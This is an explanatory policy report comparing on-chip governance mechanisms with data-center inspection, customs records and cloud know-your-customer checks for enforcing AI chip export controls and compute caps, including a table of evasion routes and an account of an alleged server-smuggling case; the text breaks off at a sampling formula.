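# On-chip governance compared with data-center inspection and cloud oversight

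## Compute rules and the ways of enforcing them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models and, by extension, the chips that supply it. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The European Union has since added requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and several research groups have drafted treaties that would cap AI training worldwide. These rules work only if someone can find out who has the chips and what they do with them. Officials can read customs and sales records, inspect data centers, require cloud companies to identify their customers, or search for undeclared sites by their power use.

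Another option is to build the check into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced this idea as "on-chip governance". Security features in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) report on the chip or limit its use so that a rule can be enforced. These features are called hardware-enabled mechanisms.

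### Why rules attach to chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are hard to regulate because anyone who has them can copy them and send them abroad in minutes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that set compute apart. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse a buyer. It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and operations.

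The supply is also unusually concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. A rule aimed at these products affects little else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

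Regulators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, but the relationship between the two changes over time. The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold catches more models each year. Better chips and algorithms also reduce the hardware that any given capability requires, so a dangerous model may eventually fall under the same threshold. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) concludes that export controls have to cover more and more hardware to keep restricting the same capability.

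### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Laws use total FLOP to measure the size of a training run and FLOP per second to measure the capacity of a chip or data center, and the two are easy to confuse.

US export law has its own measure of capacity, total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the control list of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, as reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

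TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because datasheets count each such step as two operations. So the datasheet figure already includes it, and one need only multiply by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, the data-center chip that analysts use as a yardstick, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from a data-center services firm, takes 989.5 trillion for the H200, which has the same processor with more and faster memory:

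989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The main control threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than threefold. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, so a maker can't escape the limit by quoting a different precision. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts. The speed used must be the one for dense matrices, because chips can skip the zeros in sparse matrices, which lets makers advertise a higher speed. A second test, for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, divides TPP by the area of the silicon to cover smaller chips with high performance for their size.

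Compute can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. The conversion depends on the performance metric. By total processing performance (TPP), an H200 is exactly one H100-equivalent, although its better memory makes it more useful for many tasks.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. One H100 running at its 16-bit peak would need about 320 years to perform that many operations. Running 10,000 of them at peak would take about 12 days, or about a month if they averaged 40 per cent of peak.

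### What each kind of rule forbids

Export controls forbid companies to send controlled chips to certain countries or customers without a licence. Diversion is the transfer of a chip to a person, place or use that its licence or the law does not allow. For years the American controls covered only physical shipment, so a Chinese company was free to rent the same chip in a third country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends them to remote access, which is the use of chips over a network by a customer who does not possess them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of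 Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

The new threshold equals only about 758 H100s, at 15,832 per chip, but a tenant with all of them could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year at 40 per cent of peak. The word "knows" also makes the licence duty depend on what the supplier has found out about the data center's customers.

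Domestic rules usually allow people to own chips but require them to meet certain duties if they train or release a large model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025. These rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them.

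The proposed international caps go furthest. They would ban training above a threshold for everyone, including the signatory governments' own projects, or allow it only under supervision. The enforcer of such a cap faces a state, which can close its borders to inspectors and hide a facility. The enforcer needs assurance of both correctness, meaning that people use the declared chips as they declared, and completeness, meaning that they have declared every relevant chip or site. Compliance at the declared sites cannot establish completeness.

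In the eight treaty proposals whose measures Koopmanschap and Barten sorted, on-site inspection and chip registers are more common than on-chip mechanisms. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of where chips are, and six include satellite surveillance. Four include on-chip verification, four include remote "kill switches", and only two would require compute providers to identify their customers. These counts reflect what the drafters find plausible, which may differ from what would work.

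### One chip from the factory to its second owner

Different kinds of enforcement apply at different points in a chip's life, starting with supply-chain due diligence at the fabrication plant. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a fabricator or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a controlled data-center chip. The company can rebut the presumption with performance figures from a chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion), but the customer's word alone is not enough. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. The factory is also where the maker installs the secret key that most on-chip governance features depend on.

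From there the chip goes to a server maker, which installs it in a machine with other chips, and then often to a distributor. Enforcement at this stage consists of paperwork: export licences, customs declarations, invoices, and a check of the buyer's name against BIS's Entity List of restricted organisations. But CNAS notes that someone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to uncover it and add it to the list.

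Once a server is installed in a data center, export-control officials can carry out an end-use check to confirm that it is where the buyer declared and is used as declared. Electricity demand and cooling equipment also make a data center detectable from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to some 10,000 H100-equivalents. The remote-access rule's threshold of 758 H100s is far below that. Power and site monitoring can therefore help enforce a cap on very large training runs, but can do little about a breach of the remote-access rule in a small building.

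A data center's operator may use its chips or rent them to a tenant. An inspector cannot identify the tenant by looking at the servers, and the tenant may be on another continent. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would legally require the cloud provider to verify who its customers are and who owns those customers. Providers already hold much of the other relevant information, such as chip-hours and hardware type, because they bill for it. But a KYC duty does not cover companies that use their own chips, since no provider is involved.

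An owner may sell a chip after a few weeks or a few years, but the law still applies to it. Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-access control covers later re-exports and in-country transfers, even if the present holder had no part in the original sale. However, the exporter's records end with the first buyer, and each further sale adds a party who may keep poor or false records. A chip registry, recording each chip's identity, owner and permitted location, would depend on those same parties to report the sale. The case for chip features is strongest for resold chips, because the key inside a chip stays with it when it is sold.

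A single regulation can work at several of these points. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, allowed case-by-case licences to export chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, such as the H200, to China. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before export. The buyer had to have physical security and know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. None of these conditions involved a feature in the chip.

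### How a chip identifies itself

Almost every chip feature under discussion builds on attestation, which uses standard cryptography to produce a signed statement proving which chip signed it and what firmware that chip runs. The maker fuses a secret key into the chip during manufacture, and signs a certificate that the matching public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.

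When the chip starts up, it checks that the maker has signed its firmware and takes a digital fingerprint of what it has loaded. Later a verifier, which could be the owner, the maker or a regulator, sends the chip a new random number. The chip sends back a signed reply containing that number and the fingerprint. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, the public key against the maker's certificate, and the fingerprint against the maker's list of approved firmware. The random number prevents cheating by replaying an old reply, which would contain the wrong number.

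Nvidia already offers a commercial monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that uses the company's remote attestation service to confirm the integrity of a customer's chips.

A valid reply shows only that a device holding a certain key is running certain firmware at that moment. It does not reveal the owner's name, the building's address or the nature of the computation, each of which requires a further mechanism. For instance, timing the reply limits how far away the chip can be. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because a smuggled chip, a broken one and one that its owner has unplugged all look the same from outside. The check also depends on the key staying secret, and CNAS cautions that commercial security features generally do not aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

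### Reporting and restricting, firmware and silicon

Some features report on a chip without restricting its use. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, describes a program that estimates which country a chip is in from attestation data and network delay. Customers choose whether to install it, and it contains no kill switch, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. If such a program detected a chip in a forbidden country, the chip would keep working until someone acted on that information.

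Other features restrict what a chip can do. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a cryptographic licence that it uses up as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops; in one design that Ansari describes, it falls to 1 per cent of its performance. A bandwidth limit would let a chip exchange data at high speed with only a fixed group of others, so that nobody could link thousands of them for a large training run. These features can constrain an owner who ignores a regulator. They also give whoever issues the licences power over other people's data centers, and many governments would refuse to give a foreign authority that power, however the chips were designed. Restrictions can be combined with reporting, as when a chip gets its next licence only after it has reported its location.

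A feature often does not require new silicon. O'Gara and colleagues stress that changes to firmware or drivers may be enough if a chip already has secure start-up and protected areas for computation. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Nvidia's monitoring service works on three generations of its chips, Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it can reach hardware that customers bought before the service existed. But the owner has to install it, and a smuggler will not do so unless the chip blocks outdated firmware.

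Features that must survive physical attack need new hardware. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately hardened chips, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of them are in use. Meanwhile, older chips would stay in service without the protection. CNAS therefore proposed starting with firmware licences for exported chips, then adding casings that show visible signs of tampering, and later making chips fully tamper-resistant. The casings would be useful only if inspectors checked them.

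Congress has so far avoided choosing between on-chip mechanisms and on-site audits. The Chip Security Act, which legislators were still negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" against diversion. In the version that a House committee passed in March, that term covers mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would decide which to require.

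## Evasion routes and the mechanisms that can detect them

Most compute rules rely on owners to declare which chips they have, where the chips are and what they use them for, and on regulators to check those declarations. An owner can evade these rules by leaving chips out of the declaration or by lying about the chips it declares. Evidence that would expose such a lie often won't reveal undeclared chips.

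### Completeness and correctness

Declarations are complete if they list every chip and site the rule covers, and correct if the owners use the declared chips as stated. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a country has 100,000 AI chips. If it declares 80,000 and inspectors confirm that those chips do only their declared work, the declarations are correct but incomplete. The 20,000 undeclared chips could be training a forbidden model. If the country declares all 100,000 but says that a cluster training a forbidden model is forecasting the weather, the declarations are complete but incorrect.

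A declaration can also be complete and correct and still describe a breach. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a developer who openly declares it has deployed a model and hopes nobody notices the missing approval. They treat a secret job on a declared cluster as a gap in completeness, whereas under the definitions above it is a failure of correctness, because the cluster is on the list and its owner is misusing it.

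Both terms come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and for decades it concentrated on facilities that states had declared. In 1991 it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, according to a US Department of Energy timeline. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) partly blame the agency's reliance on inspecting declared facilities for its failure to find the weapons programme sooner. In 1993 the agency began a programme to verify "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of what states declare, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022).

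The IAEA can still often confirm only that a state's declarations are correct, not that they are complete. In 2024, 137 states had accepted both full safeguards and an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. According to an IAEA account, inspectors cannot check completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state.

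### Three sub-problems

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute cap into three sub-problems: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rule, keeping new chips inside the regime by following each one from the fabrication plant to a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. If no new chip can escape the regime, the search for undeclared chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts.

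A comparison of eight treaty proposals found that monitored sites get the most attention, with 15 kinds of measure, compared with 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden capacity. These totals depend partly on how finely the comparison divides the measures. The average measure appears in just under four of the eight proposals for both monitored sites and hidden capacity, so those two groups differ in how many kinds of measure the drafters had to choose from. Two proposals have no entry under hidden capacity, though one of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), mentions satellite and energy monitoring as a possible addition.

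*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world to provide evidence of what the clusters are doing. The paper puts undeclared compute "fully outside" its scope.

This imbalance matters because an evader needs only one gap. Baker and colleagues reason that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on the route that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch nine in ten false declarations but only two in ten hidden sites, a rational evader hides a site, and better checks on declarations do not help. This reasoning depends on the routes costing about the same. A secret data center costs far more than a false declaration, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a high cost may push an evader away from a route and towards one that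 is easier to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. They do not conclude that researchers should focus on improving this search, since progress may be harder there.

### Eight routes and the evidence they leave

A restricted buyer can obtain chips through shell companies that resell them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a sales network with a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Each sale should leave an invoice and a shipping record, and the chip ends up somewhere other than its declared location. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 export rule responds to this risk by adding licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers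 with American headquarters.

A restricted user can also rent chips through a front company that appears unconnected to it. The evidence is in contracts, payments and ownership records, or in a computing bill out of proportion to the company's business.

Developers can split a training run into parts that each fall below the reporting threshold. Ansari compares this to breaking up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and cites a RAND calculation about the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its developers could in theory have presented that as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. If they had used several cloud providers, each provider would have had records of an unremarkable customer.

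A company may evade oversight by using its own chips in a known building without registering them or reporting the work. No cloud provider has records of it, but it leaves purchase records and electricity bills. A company that does register may make a false declaration, for example by describing a large training run as scientific simulation. Inspectors may detect this by comparing the declaration with the company's logs, saved copies of the model and power use. An undeclared site gives them no declaration to check, but it still draws power and gives off heat, and its staff know about it.

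Using chips that the rule doesn't cover is another way to evade it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name older chips and locally made ones as ways to avoid customs checks. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis, but warn that training methods that need less bandwidth make such hardware more useful. Buying these chips may be legal even where using them to exceed a cap on training is not.

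Finally, an owner can disable a chip feature or falsify its replies. Disabling it may only require switching off an optional function or cutting the connection. Falsifying replies is harder because the owner needs the chip's secret key or a flaw in its firmware, but Baker and colleagues list several cases in which researchers with small budgets broke the hardware security of leading companies. Signs of tampering include a chip that stops replying and damage to the chip or its casing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, suggests on-site inspectors or tamper-proof cameras to ensure that nobody physically modifies the chips.

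### What each mechanism can detect

The table shows which of five families of enforcement can detect each route. "Sees it" means an enforcer relying on that family alone would find evidence of the route. The entries are based on how the mechanisms work, not on tests.

| Route | Chip features | Customs and sales records | Data-center inspections | Customer checks by cloud providers | Power and site monitoring |
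|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale through shell buyers | Sees it only if the chip is online and reports its location | Sees it only if every seller keeps honest records | Sees it only if inspectors know which chips should be there | Does not: the buyer rents nothing | Does not: power use gives no clue to how the owner got the chips |
| Rental through a front customer | Does not: the key identifies the chip, not the tenant | Does not: the chips never change hands | Sees it only if inspectors can read the tenants' files | Sees it only if the check reaches the real owner | Does not: the load is the same whoever rents |
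| Splitting work to stay under a threshold | Sees it only if chips count their operations and someone adds up the totals | Does not: no chip moves | Sees it only if inspectors compare logs from every site | Sees it only if providers share usage data | Does not: each part resembles normal use |
| Unregistered in-house use | Sees it only if the chips must report and do | Sees it only if the company bought the chips in its own name | Sees it only if inspectors may enter private sites | Does not: no provider is involved | Sees it only if the site is large enough to stand out |
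| False declaration at a known site | Sees it only if the chip signs a record of what it ran | Does not: the chips are where the papers put them | Sees it only if inspectors can check logs or rerun work | Sees it only if the work runs on rented chips and usage data contradict it | Sees it only if the load does not fit the declared work |
| Undeclared site | Sees it only if the chips there report their location | Sees it only if chips sold exceed chips declared | Does not: inspectors need an address | Does not: the operator is nobody's customer | Sees it only if the site is large and poorly hidden |
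| Chips outside the rule's scope | Does not: the chips lack the feature | Does not: the rule requires no record of them | Sees it only if inspectors may examine all hardware | Sees it only if the duty covers all rented compute | Sees it only if many of the chips share one site |
| Disabled or falsified chip feature | Sees it only if replies stop or fail the check | Does not: tampering leaves the papers unchanged | Sees it only if inspectors examine the chips themselves | Does not: the check concerns people, not hardware | Sees it only if supposedly idle chips draw a lot of power |

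None of the 40 entries is an unconditional yes. Chip features fail outright in only two, but most of their successes depend on the chip having the feature and responding. An old chip, a chip from a maker outside the regime and a chip that its owner has unplugged all fail this condition, and each failure removes the evidence from several rows at once. Even a compliant chip cannot respond to a location ping while it is packed in a crate.

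Customer checks cover only those who rent chips, but they are still the most direct defence against a front customer, because everything else about the rental may be in order. The chips may have been sold legally and be at their declared address, and the data center may be registered.

Customs and sales records fail in five of the eight rows, more than any other family, but the other families depend on them. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the presence of the right chips only if they have a list of them. Without a list, an inspector might still notice that a building is too small for the number of chips its owner is supposed to have. Similarly, an enforcer can notice that a chip is silent only if they know the chip exists.

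For the same reason, a single score for each mechanism can mislead. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and ping-based location verification as highly effective, and customer checks as moderately effective. They acknowledge that these ratings are judgements. Each rating covers only the kind of violation that the mechanism addresses, so location verification can score highly even though it does not help against a front customer.

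Some of the conditions in the table are political. Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by whose agreement they need. A government can study satellite images, energy use, customs data and financial transactions without the consent of the country it suspects, but it needs that consent to inspect a data center. Location tracking and reporting by chips require an agreement that includes the major hardware makers. Wasil and colleagues also list whistleblowers among the methods that need no consent. The table omits whistleblowers because they could expose any of the eight routes. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

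### A case that combines three routes

Suppose a treaty forbids unlicensed training above 10^25 FLOP, keeps a register of all AI chips and requires each chip to report its location. A developer without a licence has a shell company buy 1,000 H100-equivalents. The shell company registers them at its own address and passes them to the developer, which disables the location feature and installs the chips in an undeclared warehouse. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten months.

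This plan combines resale, an undeclared site and a disabled feature. Each route has three entries in the table that begin "Sees it only if", but when the routes are combined, each makes the others harder to detect. With the feature disabled, the chips cannot reveal the resale or the site. Inspectors who do not know about the site cannot examine the chips there for tampering. The site draws about one megawatt, a tenth of the smallest load that satellites reliably find, and the shell company's records are false.

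The remaining evidence is that the register lists 1,000 chips at the shell's address and none of them responds. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest owners' chips also fail to respond. If the register covered two million chips and 1 per cent were offline for innocent reasons, the smuggled chips would be among 21,000 unresponsive ones. Checking these one by one would be slow, but sorting them by owner would make the shell stand out, because an honest owner of 1,000 chips would have about ten offline. The chip feature would then give inspectors a reason to visit the shell, where they would find the chips missing. Without the feature, the shell's entry in the register would look like any other until someone happened to check it.

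If the developer had the chips' secret keys, it could falsify the replies instead of stopping them. Other devices at the shell's address could answer in the chips' place, and neither the register nor the location check would show anything wrong. Only a physical inspection could then detect the evasion, and inspectors would have to examine the hardware carefully. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shown inspectors non-working replicas of servers already shipped to China.

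Finding the shell company would not stop the training. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that verification cannot physically prevent a violation and must rely on threats such as blocking further sales or imposing sanctions. Those threats may deter a reseller that wants to stay in business, but they are less likely to deter a developer that already has the chips it needs.

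## Tracing resold chips by paper records and by cryptographic identity

To know who owns a chip after a resale, an enforcer needs a chain of custody, an unbroken record of everyone who has held the chip, when they got it and from whom. Avellar and Grunewald borrow the method from the certification of sustainable commodities, where auditors attest that every company along the supply chain met a standard.

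Such a record can follow a shipment, a server or a chip, and people often confuse the three. A shipment has a tracking number and a customs filing, which are of little use once someone has opened the boxes. A server has a serial number, usually on a sticker, but its owner can take out the chips (often eight of them) and sell them separately. A chip has its own serial number and, in recent data-center models, the secret key used for attestation. A customs officer can confirm that the right boxes arrived by matching a shipment to its papers, and an auditor can read the sticker on a server, but neither check identifies the chips inside.

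### Tracing by paper

The paper trail starts with an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. The exporter checks the names against the government's screening lists, such as the Entity List, and files the shipment's details electronically with the US authorities. The carrier then issues a waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse logs the delivery.

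Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor pick a random sample of exported chips and trace each one through its paper records. The checker first compares the parties, quantities and destinations on the invoice and end-user statement with the export licence, then compares the licence with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's inventory. Language models could do much of this reading. There are no accredited auditors yet because BIS has no system for accrediting them.

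Besides completing the forms, exporters must inquire further when they see what BIS guidance calls "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business. They can't escape that duty by avoiding the relevant information. A beneficial-ownership check looks for the people or companies that ultimately own the buyer, often with software that searches corporate filings for links to listed companies. Avellar and Grunewald consider such checks a good way to screen buyers before a sale but not to monitor them afterwards.

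A simple name check misses a listed company's subsidiary if it trades under another name. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule to extend its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, and then suspended it. The suspension ends on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extends it (BIS, 2025).

Paper tracing is weak mainly because each seller knows only its own buyer. Under current law, Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, so they have good reason to examine their own buyers and much less reason to examine those buyers' customers. Foreign resellers are liable too, and BIS can fine them without another government's help, but it usually needs that government's cooperation to read their records.

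BIS's own records have a similar gap, because licence applications and export filings show how much a company has received over time but not how much it still has. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although data centers in BIS's Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year.

Because of these limits and the ease of forging documents, Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low. They would use the checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. That is still worth doing. Shortly after the server case described below became public, prosecutors charged three other people with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China through a company in Thailand. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, in the trade publication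 CRN, reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers had failed its due diligence and received no chips from it.

### The $2.5 billion server case

A better-prepared buyer can satisfy the same checks. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang is still at large. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which says the three deceived it. The account below is the prosecutors', and they have yet to prove it against Liaw and Chang.

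According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The buyer's server purchases totaled about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors give an amount for the diversion only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China.

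According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly first satisfied the manufacturer with false documents that named the buyer as the end user. As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases.

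For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. The Justice Department says the scheme involved thousands of these replicas. KION reports that one auditor saw them only in photos and videos, which Sun sent while the auditor was elsewhere enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for.

Some of the same replicas reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas and their boxes. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

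In December 2026, prosecutors also charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, in the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They accuse him of using his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the department describes him as a fugitive.

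The manufacturer's compliance team evidently noticed a problem, since it stopped shipments and sent auditors. Its checks failed because they compared one document with another, or a sticker with a list, and the people under suspicion could supply both. Two of those people worked for the seller, so even perfect customer screening would not have addressed their involvement.

### A signed chain of custody

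A cryptographic registry would tie a chip's ownership record to the key inside the chip instead of to a label. Much of the hardware is already in place. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that advanced chips can already prove their identity to a remote verifier. There is not yet a record of ownership linked to that identity.

1. At the factory, the maker issues a device certificate, which vouches for the chip's public key.
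2. At the first sale, the maker enters the chip in the registry under that key, with the buyer's name and the permitted location. The server maker adds the serial number of the machine that holds the chip.
3. At each resale, the seller signs a transfer that names the chip and the new owner, and the buyer countersigns it. The registry accepts the transfer only if the seller is the owner on record.
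4. Between sales, the registry regularly sends the owner a fresh random number, and the owner must return it signed with the chip's key. Cryptographers call this a proof of possession.

In the third step, the companies sign, and the chip does not need to take part. A careful buyer would still ask for a signed reply from the chip before paying, to confirm that it is the one named in the transfer.

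This system would prevent several tricks that work with paper records. Nobody can move a chip's key to a replica as they could a label. A dishonest owner can't sell the same chip to two buyers, because the registry will reject the second transfer. If a shell company dissolves, its signed transfers remain, so investigators can still see who sold it the chips and whether it recorded passing them on.

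But like any attestation, a proof of possession shows only that the chip is responding now. It does not show who controls the registered owner, since a shell company can sign a transfer as validly as an honest one. Nor does it show that the owner has the chip, because "possession" refers to the chip's possession of its key. An owner who has secretly sold a chip can forward the random number to the new holder over the internet and pass back the signed reply. To catch this, the registry must also check the chip's location, but both the proof and the location check fail if someone extracts the key. If the chip does not reply, the registry can identify the last recorded owner but not where the chip went.

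### Where the registry would have raised an alarm

If this registry had been running in 2024, when the Southeast Asian company placed its first orders, it would not have flagged the sale, because the company really was the buyer. It also would not have detected the servers moving to Taiwan, to the buyer and on to China, because chips in boxes are switched off and can't respond.

The first possible warning would have been a missed proof of possession after delivery. The buyer claimed to be keeping the servers in storage, which would have excused the missed proof if the registry let owners store chips indefinitely. With a 90-day limit on storage, all the chips from the 2024 orders would have been overdue by the spring of 2025, months before the August audit. The smugglers could still have avoided missing the proofs if the Chinese customers had agreed to connect the chips and sign replies on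 the buyer's behalf. Those customers would then have had to keep cooperating for as long as they used the chips, and a location check could have exposed them.

The audit would have been the surest chance to detect the replicas. An auditor could have picked servers at random, switched them on, disconnected them from any outside network and plugged in a laptop to request a signed reply. A replica could not have replied because it has no key to sign with. However, switching on the servers would also have exposed the replicas, and Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. A chip's identity adds protection against a more expensive deception, in which the smugglers borrow working servers for the day or show the same ones at two warehouses.

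Even with cryptography, an honest auditor would have been needed to make sure that each reply came from the machine in the room. Someone who accepts photos of a warehouse might also accept replies that come through a network cable from China. The registry would still have made collusion harder, because a reply has to contain the new random number and match the key of a particular chip, so old photos and copied serial numbers are useless.

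### How many chips are diverted, and how many checks would find them

Estimates of the total amount of smuggling are old and span a wide range. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) gives a rough guess that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. The guess was based on little besides reports of small underground markets in Shenzhen and evidence posted online. That guess and the paper's forecast are now out of date but still useful for comparison.

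The researchers forecast that smugglers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. They based this on a study of the possible routes, on the enforcement and compliance practices of the time, and on simulations of the two routes they considered most likely. Under different plausible assumptions, the simulations gave anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The upper end was about 4 per cent of the AI chips they expected the world to produce in 2025. They presented the results mainly as evidence that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

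If the allegations are true, the server case gives a minimum number of chips. On the rough assumption that servers cost about $50,000 per chip, $510 million corresponds to about 10,000 chips. One group would have moved that many in a few weeks, several times the 2023 guess for a whole year. Prosecutions can't give a total because they include only the schemes that investigators discovered.

An enforcer does not need to know the total to find out whether large-scale smuggling is going on. CNAS proposed that BIS set up a registry of exported chips and then inspect a random sample. If S is the number of registered chips, N the smallest number of missing chips that the enforcer wants to detect, and p the desired chance of finding at least one of them, the number of inspections needed is:

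n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

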